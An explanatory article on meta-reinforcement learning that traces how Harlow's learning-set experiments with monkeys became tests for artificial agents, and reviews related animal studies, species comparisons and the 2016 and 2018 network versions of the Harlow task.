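# Animal and human learning experiments as tests for artificial agents that learn to learn

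## From a learning experiment to a test for artificial agents

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is improvement in the ability to learn. An animal, person or machine that learns to learn masters new problems of a familiar kind faster than it mastered earlier ones. The American psychologist Harry Harlow described the effect in monkeys in 1949. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since devised many experiments that show it, including gambles with unknown odds and mazes with a hidden reward.

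Researchers in artificial intelligence now run the same experiments on computer programs. In this field, an agent is a program that chooses actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Reinforcement learning trains agents by reward alone, without showing them the correct answers. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), and Duan, Schulman and colleagues, in *RL²* (2016), independently worked out how to test a reinforcement learner for meta-learning. Most later work on the subject builds on these two papers.

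An experiment designed for a monkey has to be translated into a program before an artificial agent can take part. In the original experiment, the monkey lifts an object and finds either food or nothing. The program must specify the possible actions, a number for the reward, and what changes when the experimenter brings out new objects. A careless translation can let an agent score well without learning anything during the test.

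### Trials, problems, episodes and meta-tasks

The simplest case is the two-armed bandit, a task named after the slot machine. A player faces two levers, each of which pays out with a probability the player does not know.

A trial is one choice and its outcome, such as pulling a lever and winning or not winning. In a maze, a trial may be a short run of choices that ends in an outcome. A problem is one pair of levers, for instance one with a 30% chance of winning and one with an 80% chance. An episode is the agent's series of trials on one problem, and it usually begins with the agent's short-term memory cleared. The meta-task is the whole family of problems, which all have two levers with odds that stay fixed during an episode but change from problem to problem.

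Terminology varies among the original papers. Duan and colleagues use "trial" for the whole run on one problem and "episode" for a part of that run, such as one of several walks through the same maze. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) follow them in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, and also call the whole run a "lifetime".

### Slow and fast learning

Experience can change both the weights and the activity of a neural network. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they change only when a training algorithm adjusts them. The activity is the current value of each unit, and it changes with every input. In a recurrent network, the units also receive their own previous activity, so the activity after the tenth trial can still carry information from the first nine.

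Slow learning changes the network's weights over many problems during training. Fast learning changes behaviour within a single problem through the network's activity, while the weights stay fixed. Beck and colleagues call slow learning the outer loop and fast learning the inner loop.

The learning process that training produces can be much faster than the training itself. Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) trained a network with a learning rate of 0.00005, the setting that limits how far each update moves the weights. They then used the trained network's choices to estimate how strongly each new outcome shifted its preference between two options. This second learning rate was orders of magnitude larger.

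### States, actions and rewards

A reinforcement learning task is usually written as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. A full definition also includes a rule for the starting state, a number of steps, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

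A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

Written this way, a single bandit problem has only one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. An agent that knows the odds can pull the better lever every time, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing which problem from the family it is facing.

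A partially observable Markov decision process models that ignorance. The agent receives an observation, or stimulus, instead of the state itself. An observation may fit several states, so the agent must infer the state from what has happened so far. Beck and colleagues show how a family of ordinary problems becomes one partially observable problem. The hidden state consists of the identity of the current problem and the agent's current position within it. The observation consists of the position, the agent's last action and the reward it brought. In the bandit the position never changes, so the hidden state is in effect the two payout probabilities.

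Unlike in most partially observable problems, the observation here has to include the reward, because the reward function is part of what the agent does not know and past rewards are evidence about it.

So no policy based on the current stimulus alone can be the best one. The best policy depends on the history, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant in it, such as a probability for each problem the agent might be facing. Suppose that every payout probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, and that lever 0 then pays on three of four pulls and lever 1 on neither of two. The expected probabilities are now 4/6, about 0.67, for lever 0 and 1/4 for lever 1 (wins plus one, divided by pulls plus two). Lever 0 is more likely to pay on the next pull, but a player with many trials left may have reason to try lever 1 again.

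In principle, the best policy can be calculated exactly. Duan and colleagues trace this idea to the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum, who pointed out in 1960 that the calculation is usually impractical. They proposed training a network to approximate the best policy instead.

### The set-up of 2016

In the bandit experiment by Wang and colleagues, training and testing ran as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a new problem, here two payout probabilities, each anywhere between 0 and 1. It also resets the network's activity.
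2. On each trial the network receives its last action, the reward that followed, and the trial number. In tasks with stimuli it receives the current stimulus as well.
3. The network puts out a probability for each action. The program picks an action accordingly and pays out a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The episode ends after 100 trials. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, advantage actor-critic, uses the choices and rewards to adjust the weights so that the total reward rises.
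5. Steps 1 to 4 repeat for 20,000 episodes, or two million choices.
6. The experimenters set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the weights, and run the network on 300 new episodes. Its activity goes on changing from trial to trial.

The network was small, with 48 long short-term memory units, whose internal gates control what each unit keeps and what it drops. Nobody programmed a strategy for bandits into it, but training favored developing one. Neither lever is better on average across the family of bandits, so a network that always pulls the same lever earns an average of 0.5 per trial. To earn more, it has to base its choices on the rewards of the current episode.

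The version by Duan and colleagues differs mainly in how it treats problems that the agent can attempt more than once. Their network keeps its activity from one attempt to the next and loses it only when the problem changes, and an extra input signals that an attempt has ended. Training maximises the discounted total reward over all attempts, so the agent can benefit from using its first attempt to search a maze if the second is then quicker. Duan and colleagues mostly used loosely structured families of problems, such as bandits with independent odds, while Wang and colleagues were more interested in families with regularities that a learner can exploit.

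Both built on earlier work in which a recurrent network received, at each step, the correct answer to the previous step. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had shown that such a network could keep learning new tasks with its weights fixed. The 2016 work replaced the correct answer with the last action and its reward, which measures only how good that action was. An agent must then also explore, because it learns nothing about a lever it never pulls.

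### Two controls: frozen weights and a missing reward

The frozen-weight test separates the two kinds of learning. If an agent's choices improve during an episode while its weights are frozen, the training algorithm cannot be the cause. Wang and colleagues made this argument explicit in 2018, concluding that the activity of the recurrent network must be carrying out some learning procedure.

The test shows little if its problems also appeared in training, since the weights may then hold the answers. Bandit odds drawn from a continuous range will hardly ever repeat, but when the stock of problems is limited, the experimenters have to set some aside for testing. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as splitting whole tasks into some for training and others for validation and testing.

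An agent that learns quickly on new problems may still lack a general ability to learn. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the hypothesis that the early networks recognised which training problems a new problem resembled and acted as if they were facing one of those. This would still be fast learning, since the agent has to gather the evidence within the episode. It would also explain why these networks did well mainly on problems similar to their training problems.

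Wang and colleagues tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and discount factor for the bandit task and reported the average of the five best. They selected those five on one half of the test episodes and measured them on the other half, so that lucky scores during selection would not inflate the reported result. That result still describes well-tuned networks, and a network with arbitrary settings might do much worse.

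The second control removes only the reward from the network's inputs. The training algorithm still uses the reward to adjust the weights. When Wang and colleagues did this, performance fell to chance on every bandit task, including an easy one in which one lever gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%.

This outcome was predictable from the design, because without the reward the network's inputs are only its own past actions and the trial number, and neither depends on the odds. The control is still worth running, since a score above chance would have meant that the answer was leaking through another input or that the draw of problems favoured one lever. The drop to chance shows that the agent gets its information about the current problem from the rewards, but not how cleverly it uses them. A simple rule such as win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a reward and changes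 it otherwise, would also fail without the last reward.

### The same test in a living brain

Nobody can freeze all the connections in an animal's brain, but Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, found a partial equivalent. Their mice licked one of two spouts for water, and each spout's odds of giving water changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. The researchers used light to block an enzyme that connections between neurons need to strengthen. They blocked it in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, for three seconds after every choice over 30 training sessions. The five treated mice were slower than five control mice to acquire a good strategy across sessions. In mice that were already experts, learning from trial to trial did not depend on the enzyme.

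Recurrent networks trained on the same task, with weights fixed during each session of 500 trials, also learned to follow recent rewards. This supports the idea that a brain, too, can use slow changes in its connections to develop a faster form of learning that relies on neural activity. However, the evidence covers only one enzyme in one brain region, and connections elsewhere may have kept changing. Other studies are consistent with this idea but test it less directly. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* reports fast and slow adjustment in people, but its design could not show where in the brain either process occurs. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* links the emergence of a new learning strategy to changed patterns of brain activity, but does not measure the connections themselves.

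### What followed

Later work kept the frozen-weight test but largely replaced the recurrent network with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which can take a long record of past actions and rewards as input. Moeini and colleagues trace this line of work, now called in-context reinforcement learning, back to the two papers of 2016. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extended it to language-model agents in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, training them to explore and to learn from feedback at test time. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) proved that a simplified transformer block can carry out the update steps of standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on the experience in its input.

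### A format for writing a meta-task down

Each of the 2016 experiments had its own code and conventions. *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (Miconi, 2023) proposed a common format that covers bandits, Harlow's task, the two-step task used in neuroscience, and simple mazes. The format describes a meta-task as a partially observable Markov decision process in which some quantities are variables.

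The fixed part is a list of states, the stimulus (possibly none) the agent receives in each state, the available actions, and a table of transition probabilities. The agent receives only the stimulus, never the number of the state.

An ordered list of rules determines the rewards. Under each rule, taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ brings reward r with probability p. A rule can leave some of s, a and s′ unspecified, and it then applies whatever their values. If several rules fit, the last one on the list applies. For example, if an early rule gives a reward of 1 for any action in state 2, and a later rule gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.5 for action 0 in state 2, then action 0 falls under the later rule and every other action under the earlier one. General rules can therefore come first, followed by their exceptions.

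The variables turn one task into a family of tasks. For every new problem, the program draws new values for them, and a variable that occurs in several places has the same value in each. Stimuli, reward probabilities, and the states or actions to which a rule applies can all vary. A "special state" is a variable that stands for one of the states. It is useful when a single location matters, such as the place of the reward in a maze. The rule refers to the special state, and each new problem assigns it a different state number. Miconi also allows flags, which record that something has happened earlier, so that a door can give a reward only after the agent has picked up the key.

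The two-armed bandit uses only a few of these features. Written out in full, it looks like this:

| Element | Two-armed bandit |
|---|---|
| States | One, state 0, which is also the starting state |
| Stimulus | None |
| Actions | 0 (first lever) and 1 (second lever) |
| Transitions | Both actions lead back to state 0 with probability 1 |
| Reward rule 1 | From state 0, action 0, any next state: reward 1 with probability p₀ |
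| Reward rule 2 | From state 0, action 1, any next state: reward 1 with probability p₁ |
| Variables | p₀ and p₁, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for every new problem |
| Special states and flags | None |
| End of the episode | After a fixed number of steps, for example 100 |

For one problem the program might draw p₀ = 0.31 and p₁ = 0.78. If the agent chooses action 1, rule 2 applies and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.78. After 100 steps the program draws two new numbers. The rest of the table is the same in every problem, so slow learning can build it into the weights. The agent has to find out the two probabilities again in each episode.

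### Which experiments qualify

Under Miconi's criterion, a genuine meta-task must require the agent to learn and use "new, unpredictable information" in each new episode. The agent can learn the task's constant structure slowly over many episodes, but it must learn the details quickly within each episode because they vary.

Many classic learning experiments fail this criterion as they stand. If an animal has to choose between a red and a green key, and red always brings food, the correct answer never changes. An artificial agent can store "choose red" in its weights during training and score perfectly with its weights frozen, without learning anything during the test. The experiment becomes a meta-task once the rewarded colour or, better, the pair of stimuli changes from problem to problem.

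But variation alone is not enough. Suppose that a bandit's first lever always pays between 60% and 90% of the time and its second between 10% and 40%. The problems differ, but the first lever is always the right choice. Miconi warns against such families, in which one policy is best for every problem, and gives a way to detect them. The experimenter draws several problems, computes the best policy for each, and tries each policy on all the other problems. If every policy does as well on the other problems as their own best policies do, the family does not require learning.

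This filter catches only the extreme case. A family in which the first lever is better in 95% of problems would pass, even though an agent that always pulls that lever would be right nearly every time. Experimenters can also report the score of the best fixed policy, so that readers can see how much the agent gained by learning within the episode.

An agent also does not need to learn if its input reveals which problem it is facing. Beck and colleagues treat this as a separate, easier case, called multi-task reinforcement learning, in which the agent does not have to explore to identify the task.

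## Harlow's learning-set experiments with animals

In each problem of Harlow's experiment, the monkey sees two new objects and can find out which one hides the food only by choosing one.

The idea that practice improves learning itself was already familiar in 1949. Thomas (2019), in *Learning to learn*, dates it to the 1890s at the latest and notes that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson drew imaginary learning curves in 1942 that closely resemble the ones Harlow later measured. Harlow contributed a way to measure the effect and a name for what the animal acquires, a learning set, which he described as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters".

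### The 1949 experiment

Eight rhesus monkeys worked at the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, a tray with food wells that Harlow designed mainly to keep the experimenter from giving the animal unintended clues. Two easily distinguished objects covered two of the wells, and one of them hid a piece of food. The monkey pushed one object aside and took any food under it. The food stayed under the same object throughout a problem, but the objects' left and right positions varied at random from trial to trial, so always reaching to one side did not help.

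Each monkey worked through 344 problems, or roughly 3,800 trials. The first 32 problems lasted 50 trials each, the next 200 lasted six, and the last 112 lasted about nine.

The first trial of a problem only provides information, since even the most experienced monkey can do no better than chance on it, so learning can first show on trial 2. Over the first 8 problems, the monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials and then improved gradually over the later trials of each problem. Over the last 112 problems, they chose correctly on more than 90% of second trials. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, rules out two simple explanations for this improvement. The correct objects had no feature in common that a monkey could have learned. The monkeys were also not merely getting used to the apparatus, because in such experiments they usually practise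 pushing single objects aside for food before the problems begin.

The best strategy is win-stay, lose-shift applied to the objects. In a six-trial problem, it averages 0.5 correct choices on trial 1 and is right on all five later trials, for an average total of 5.5. Guessing averages 3. Win-stay, lose-shift applied to the left and right positions also averages 3, because the correct object changes sides at random.

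A monkey that learned from rewards but not from their absence would repeat a rewarded choice and guess after an unrewarded one. It would be right on 75% of second trials, because it would always be right in the half of problems that began with a reward and right half the time in the others. Over six trials it would average about 5.0 correct choices, not far below the best possible score. The six-trial total therefore hardly distinguishes this monkey from a perfect one, but the trial 2 score does. Harlow's monkeys must have learned from both outcomes, because if half of their first choices were right, a score above 90% on trial 2 requires them to have been right more than 80% of the time after an unrewarded first choice.

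In the last 112 problems Harlow added a reversal, moving the food to the other object after some trials with a pair. An animal that follows win-stay, lose-shift gets the first trial after the change wrong and every later one right. Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), who adapted the experiment for wolves and dogs in *Going back to “basics”*, note that Harlow's monkeys were almost 100% correct on the second trial of the last reversals. The monkeys also did better throughout the reversals than they had on the original task, although a reversal should be harder because the animal must give up a choice that has been rewarded. Their earlier practice probably carried over.

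In 1944 Harlow had described monkeys that solved a new pair within a single trial as learning "insightfully", a term from the Gestalt psychologists, who held that solutions can come suddenly and not only by trial and error. The 1949 curves show that the ability to solve problems this suddenly builds up slowly. Braun, Mehring and Wolpert (2010), in *Structure learning in action*, make the same point in terms of control theory. Over many problems the monkeys learned the structure of the task, which is that one object brings food and the other does not. In each new problem they then only had to find out which object brought food. Braun and colleagues compare this to a machine with a hundred dials. A user who has discovered how the good settings go together can turn a single master dial instead of searching through every combination.

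### Four kinds of error

Harlow reported in 1950 that the monkeys' mistakes were not random. They followed four habits, which Harlow called error factors.

| Error factor | What the monkey does | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus perseveration | Keeps choosing the wrong object because it likes that object or avoids the other | Several errors in a row |
| Differential cue | Confuses the object that hid the food with the side where the food was | Extra errors when the correct object first changes sides |
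| Position preference | Reaches to the same side wherever the correct object is | Repeated choices of the left or the right well |
| Response shift | Leaves the correct object to try the other one | More errors after a rewarded choice than after an unrewarded one |

The differential cue arises because the first trial is ambiguous. A monkey that finds food under a cube on the left might conclude that either the cube or the left side matters. To measure this confusion, Harlow divided the errors on the trial when the correct object first switched sides by the errors on matching trials when it had not yet switched. If monkeys made 30 errors in the first case and 20 in the second, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the side no longer misled them.

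Harlow found that this ratio approached 1 as training went on, but Davis, McDowell and Thorson found in 1953 that it rose slightly, if it changed at all, even though the number of errors fell. Their monkeys made fewer mistakes without becoming any less likely to be misled by position in particular. Position preferences accounted for only a few of the errors in monkeys. Harlow attributed response shifts to a tendency to explore. Trying the other option now and then can help in a bandit task with uncertain odds, but not in Harlow's task, where one trial is enough to show where the food is.

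### After a win and after a loss

A rewarded first choice and an unrewarded one both identify the correct object. Early in training, monkeys make more correct choices after a rewarded first choice, but later they make more after an unrewarded one. Medin notes a possible exception for flat patterns that are hard to tell apart, where a rewarded first choice seems to help more throughout training.

Preferences for particular objects complicate the comparison between rewarded and unrewarded first trials. A monkey that begins with its favourite object and finds food there can keep choosing it without having learned anything. To avoid this, several researchers presented a single object on trial 1, with or without food, and introduced the second object afterwards. In these experiments, an unrewarded first trial led to fewer errors than a rewarded one at every stage of training.

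Even this result is hard to interpret. Monkeys tend to approach new objects, so they seem to learn more from an unrewarded trial and less from a rewarded one than they really do. The preliminary practice with single objects may also have taught them to pay little attention to an object that appears alone. In an unpublished study by Schrier and Harlow, the first object covered the centre well, which the monkeys had otherwise seen used only in that practice. The advantage of unrewarded trials was then five times the usual 10%, so the monkeys had learned almost nothing from the rewarded ones.

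Another experiment shows that monkeys remember less than the phrase "win-stay, lose-shift" suggests. In 1963 Lockhart, Parks and Davenport replaced one of the two objects after the first trial. When they replaced the object that the monkey had not chosen, the monkeys were right on 85% of second trials. When they replaced the chosen object, performance fell to chance whether or not the first choice had been correct. A monkey that took a loss to mean that the other object was correct should have reliably chosen that object on the second trial. These monkeys seem to have learned only about the object they had touched. Bowman and Takemura later found that monkeys could learn something about the unchosen object too after long practice, although the animals may only have recognised it as familiar.

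### What do the monkeys learn?

Medin's review compares three accounts of what a reward does to the monkey: it strengthens a response, strengthens a hypothesis, or changes what the monkey expects.

In the first account, which goes back to the psychologists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, every reward automatically strengthens the tendency to choose the rewarded object. A version that Reese proposed in 1964 correctly predicts that wins help more early in training and losses help more later. It also implies that monkeys must overcome their preferences for particular objects before they can solve new problems quickly, and that they remember individual problems less well as training goes on.

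Bessemer's 1966 experiments count against both implications. Monkeys with long practice remembered individual problems well after 24 hours. They showed forgetting only on problems in which their first choice had been wrong. They had presumably begun with the object they preferred, so they still had preferences after long practice. When Bessemer presented objects singly, which removed the influence of preference, the difference in forgetting disappeared.

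A more basic difficulty is that a reward can also teach a monkey to change its choice. Brown, McDowell and others gave separate groups of monkeys two-trial problems, each group with a different rule (win-stay, win-shift, lose-stay or lose-shift). Under win-shift, for example, the first choice always brought food, and on the second trial the food was under the other object. Monkeys learned all four rules, but win-stay was by far the hardest, and in a few experiments they never learned it. If rewards strengthen choices directly, it should be the easiest. The attraction of new objects may have played a part, but Medin finds no clear explanation. Riopelle also showed that a marble on the first trial could signal which object would bring food on later trials. The marble worked at least as well as food, which suggests that a first reward matters mainly as a signal.

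Hypothesis theories avoid this problem by assuming that rewards strengthen strategies, not single choices, so a monkey can learn win-shift as well as win-stay. In Harlow's version, the correct response is available from the start, and the monkey only has to suppress the four error habits. Harlow's student Marvin Levine included the correct strategy among the competing ones. After the first trial, win-stay, lose-shift earns a reward every time, while a habit such as "choose the left one" earns one only half the time, so the correct strategy gradually becomes dominant. Levine's model predicted the frequency of some patterns of choice from the frequency of others quite well.

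Hypothesis theories have more trouble explaining memory for individual problems. Harlow was wrong in 1949 to doubt that the monkeys could do much better than chance on the first trial of an old problem. He reasoned that they had acquired a general ability, not hundreds of separate habits. But when Mason, Blazek and Harlow unintentionally repeated 90 six-trial problems after a month, young monkeys did better than chance on the first trial. In 1959 Strong trained four monkeys extensively on 72 pairs, and they chose correctly 90% of the time after intervals of 30 to 210 days.

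In Restle's 1958 mathematical model, the monkey learns to rely on abstract cues that hold for every problem and to ignore those that hold only within one, such as "the cube has the food". The model therefore predicts that old problems will stop influencing new ones, an effect that Riopelle called transfer suppression. To look for it, Riopelle gave monkeys six problems a day for 63 days, and the sixth reversed one of the day's earlier problems. On the first trials of these reversals, the monkeys chose wrongly 80% of the time at first but eventually only 60%, which suggests that the earlier problem had little influence left.

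Stollnitz and Schrier pointed out that Riopelle's monkeys had largely formed their learning set before this change began, so the change could not have caused it. They then tried the procedure with monkeys that already had a learning set. These monkeys chose correctly on the first trial of only 17% of reversals, so they clearly remembered the old answers. Rhesus monkeys improved with practice, and one rose significantly above chance. Forgetting the old answers could only have raised its score to chance, so it must have learned that the answer changes when familiar objects return.

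Medin's own theory starts from memory for particular objects. On each trial the monkey considers the two objects and the two sides, predicts how much reward each will bring, and chooses the most promising. Success with many objects raises the reward it expects from any similar object, including both members of a new pair. This draws its attention to the objects and away from the sides, though it does not favour the correct object. A single outcome is then enough to make the monkey prefer one object to the other. According to Medin, training mainly changes the monkey's expectations, and the improvement requires no abstract grasp of the task. In a computer simulation, the theory reproduced the learning curves, the changing effect of wins and losses, and the pattern of errors. When Medin wrote, it had not yet been tested independently.

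Studies of how much variety the training problems need provide evidence for both of the last two accounts. Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on six fixed problems, and they then did no better on the standard task than monkeys without this training. Six fixed problems can be memorised, much as an artificial agent can store fixed answers in its weights. In 1955 Riopelle used only four objects but combined them in every possible way, so that each was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. Five monkeys that had already learned ten ordinary problems went through 216 of these problems and then did excellently on new objects straight away. This favours a general strategy, since four objects are a narrow basis for generalising to all others.

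But variety in the objects also matters. Riopelle and Moon gave some monkeys seven familiar problems and three new ones a day, and others ten new ones. The monkeys given only new problems did better on a later series of new problems, even compared with monkeys whose familiar problems had correct answers that changed at random. Medin's theory would predict this.

Apes may differ from monkeys here. Schusterman trained chimpanzees on repeated reversals of a single pair of objects, and they then solved problems with new objects efficiently from the second trial. Medin interprets this as transfer of a general win-stay, lose-shift strategy. Monkeys improved much less after similar training.

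The label "win-stay, lose-shift" describes a trained animal's choices, but the animal may not be following that rule. Thomas (2012), in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, argues that an animal could get the same results by quickly associating one object with food and remembering it for a few trials. Thomas and colleagues gave rats problems in which the food went with the odd one out among several scents, and the rats acquired a learning set without acquiring the concept of oddness. They averaged 76% correct on trial 2 over 60 problems but stayed at chance on trial 1, when the concept would have been enough to choose correctly.

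### Ranking species by their learning sets

The task needs no language and little equipment, and researchers soon used it to compare the intelligence of species. In 1965 Warren plotted six species' scores on trial 2. A rhesus monkey scored highest, at 85% correct after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel reached only 60% after 1,800. Hodos extended the comparison to 16 species in 1970. A child with an IQ of 136 was right every time after 100 problems, and a tree shrew was still at chance after 1,000.

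Warren withdrew the idea in 1974. Primates have unusually good eyesight, and Warren saw no way to tell how much of other mammals' poor scores came from weaker vision rather than a weaker ability to learn. Rats are colour-blind and otherwise see poorly, yet most experiments on them used objects that differed in colour, shape and size.

Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, uses this case to show how misleading comparisons can be. Rats trained on three-dimensional objects reached only about 75% correct on trials 2 to 10 after 78 problems. When other researchers used odours, rats improved much faster and rivalled monkeys. The odd-one-out study with rats adds some support, though it used only a few animals and its task differed slightly from Harlow's.

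The psychologist Euan Macphail generalized from such cases in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), arguing that apparent differences in intelligence may come from "contextual variables", such as how well an animal perceives the stimuli, how easily it can make the required movement, and how much it wants the reward. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) concluded that no experiment had demonstrated a difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates, and that researchers should assume there was none until an experiment showed otherwise. Macphail also endorsed Hodos and Campbell's earlier criticism of ranking living species from lower to higher. Species sit at the tips of a branching tree, so ranking their scores does not retrace the evolution of intelligence.

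Most published responses to Macphail's hypothesis were hostile, according to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021). Macphail acknowledged that the list of possible contextual variables is endless, which means a defender of the hypothesis can explain away any failure by pointing to a variable that nobody has tested. Colombo and Scarf (2020) reply in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* that some contextual variables are far more plausible than others. They accept that vertebrates do not differ in kind, but argue that species differ in how much help they need. In a picture-matching task, pigeons can generalise to new pictures as well as monkeys do, but they must first train with three pictures and peck the sample 20 times, while monkeys need two pictures and a single response.

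Macphail's main opponents hold the ecological view that species evolve mental abilities suited to their surroundings, just as they evolve suitable bodies. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* examines the dispute in light of newer research on birds. The learning-set rankings do not help settle it, because rats rose from near the bottom to the level of monkeys when experimenters used smells instead of sights as stimuli.

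The amount of training also differed. Rivas-Blanco and colleagues point out that one study gave rats only eight problems, and that only five of its 20 rats reached 80% correct on all of them. Pigeons in another study reached about 60% on trial 2 after 120 problems, but Harlow's monkeys had 344, and the study cannot show how well the pigeons would have done after that many.

### Wolves and dogs

Rivas-Blanco and colleagues compared two closely related species reared under similar conditions, beginning with 17 wolves and 22 dogs at a research centre in Austria. People had raised all of them by hand from the age of ten days, and the animals regularly took part in other experiments.

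One experimenter held the animal by the collar and looked down or closed her eyes to avoid giving hints. A second experimenter placed two objects on the floor, up to two metres apart. One object covered a piece of meat or sausage, and the experimenter had smeared the other with food so that smell would not reveal the answer. The animal chose by touching an object. Each session had ten trials, and the animals usually had one session a week.

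An animal moved on to a new pair once it had chosen correctly on at least nine of the ten trials in a session. An animal that guessed would do this in about 1% of sessions. The researchers prevented the animals from relying on colour. For example, if a correct object was purple, the next purple object that animal saw was a wrong one.

Fifteen dogs and 16 wolves completed 15 pairs. The dogs needed an average of 43.3 sessions and the wolves 39.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both species needed fewer sessions for later pairs and made more correct choices within the first session of a new pair. By the fifteenth pair, they chose correctly about 75% of the time in that session. Harlow's trained monkeys had near-perfect scores, but only after many more problems. On problems 9 to 16, the monkeys had started at 50% and reached a little over 80% by the sixth trial, so the early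 parts of the curves look similar. The researchers could not tell whether wolves and dogs would eventually have matched the monkeys.

Animals that solved new pairs reliably, usually after more than 30 pairs, went on to a reversal phase with a single pair. The food switched to the other object after each successful session. Eight wolves and six dogs began this phase, and seven wolves and three dogs completed 15 reversals. The dogs made fewer errors than the wolves in the first session after each switch. Both species improved in these first sessions as the reversals went on, but the number of sessions they needed to reach the criterion of nine correct choices out of ten did not fall. This strict criterion may have hidden some of the progress, since an animal that improved from four correct choices to eight still failed the session.

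The dogs' advantage fits the idea that life around people, where food sources change unpredictably, favoured animals that give up old habits easily. But only three dogs were left at the end, so the advantage may be due to chance. If it is real, dogs may be better at suppressing a choice that was once rewarded, or they may have learned the original choice less firmly and so had less to unlearn. The experiment did not measure memory separately, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

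## The Harlow task given to neural networks

In 2016 Wang and colleagues adapted Harlow's experiment into a computer game for a recurrent network. The network faces a simulated screen and chooses a picture by turning its gaze directly to it, whereas Harlow's monkeys lifted objects off a tray.

### From the tray to the screen

At each time step the network receives an 84-by-84-pixel image of its view of the screen, its last action and its last reward. A trial begins with a small cross in the middle of a blank screen. The network can turn left or right, about 4.4 degrees at a time, or do nothing. If it holds the cross in the centre of its view for four time steps, it earns a reward of 0.2. The cross then vanishes and two photographs appear, one on each side. The network chooses a photograph by turning until that photograph is centred in its view. One photograph brings a reward of 1 and the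 other −1. Both then disappear, and the cross returns ten time steps later.

Each episode lasts up to ten trials with the same two photographs, which switch sides at random. Before the next episode, the program clears the network's activity and draws two photographs from a set of 1,000 from ImageNet, a large public image collection. For the test, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and used another 1,000 photographs that were not used in training.

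| Element | Harlow's monkeys | The network of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | Two objects on a tray | Two photographs on a simulated screen |
| Start of a trial | The experimenter presents the tray | The network looks at the cross (reward 0.2) |
| Choice | Pushing an object aside | Turning until a photograph is centred |
| Correct choice | Food | Reward of 1 |
| Wrong choice | An empty well | Reward of −1 |
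| Trials per problem | 50, later six, later about nine | Ten |
| Memory between problems | The monkey keeps it | The program clears it |

In the simulated Harlow task, the screen fills only 65 of the 360 degrees through which the network can turn, so an untrained network can lose sight of it. A skilled network needs 20 to 30 time steps per trial, and its activity must preserve what it learned on trial 1 through all those steps. In the two-armed bandit, by contrast, the last reward arrives just before the next choice.

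The network receives a penalty of −1 for a wrong choice, whereas Harlow's monkeys found only an empty well. The penalty makes the task easier because most time steps bring no reward. If a wrong choice also brought 0, the network would have to infer its mistake from the disappearance of the photographs.

### The highest possible score

On the first trial the network has no information about which photograph is correct, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The outcome shows which photograph is correct whichever one the network chose, so the network can earn 1 on each of the other nine trials. The highest expected total reward from its choices is therefore 9. A network that chooses at random on every trial averages 0.

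Looking at the cross adds up to 10 × 0.2 = 2 points to either score. A network can earn these points without learning anything about the photographs, so experimenters should report the reward from choices separately.

As with the monkeys, the second trial is more informative than the total score, because a network that repeated a rewarded choice but guessed after a penalty would still average about 8 points out of 9 over ten trials.

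### Which networks succeeded

On this stricter test, the successful networks always chose the rewarded photograph from the second trial on, whether their first choice had been right or wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared a network with one layer of long short-term memory units to a network with two stacked layers. They trained each design 100 times with its best settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements. The stacked design reached the ceiling with 43% of seeds and the single-layer design with 26%. The result shows that this kind of training can produce a network that learns a new pair in one trial, but not that it usually does.

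The failures are hard to interpret. A network that could learn the rule might still fail because it never learns to keep facing the screen, cannot tell the photographs apart, or forgets the outcome before the next trial.

In 2018 Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues repeated the experiment with six trials per pair, as in the longest phase of Harlow's training. With six trials, the highest expected reward from choices is 5. Of the 50 networks they trained, 14 (28%) reached top performance. They also replaced the reward in the network's input with the reward prediction error, the difference between the received and expected reward, and found comparable behaviour. Fast learning evidently does not need the reward itself as an input if another input carries the same information.

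### Learning curves and amounts of training

Wang and colleagues compared the learning curves of their 14 successful networks with those of Harlow's monkeys. Each curve shows the share of correct choices on trials 1 to 6 at one stage of training. For both networks and monkeys, the curves from early in training rise slowly from chance over the six trials. The curves from late in training start at chance on trial 1 and jump to nearly 100% on trial 2.

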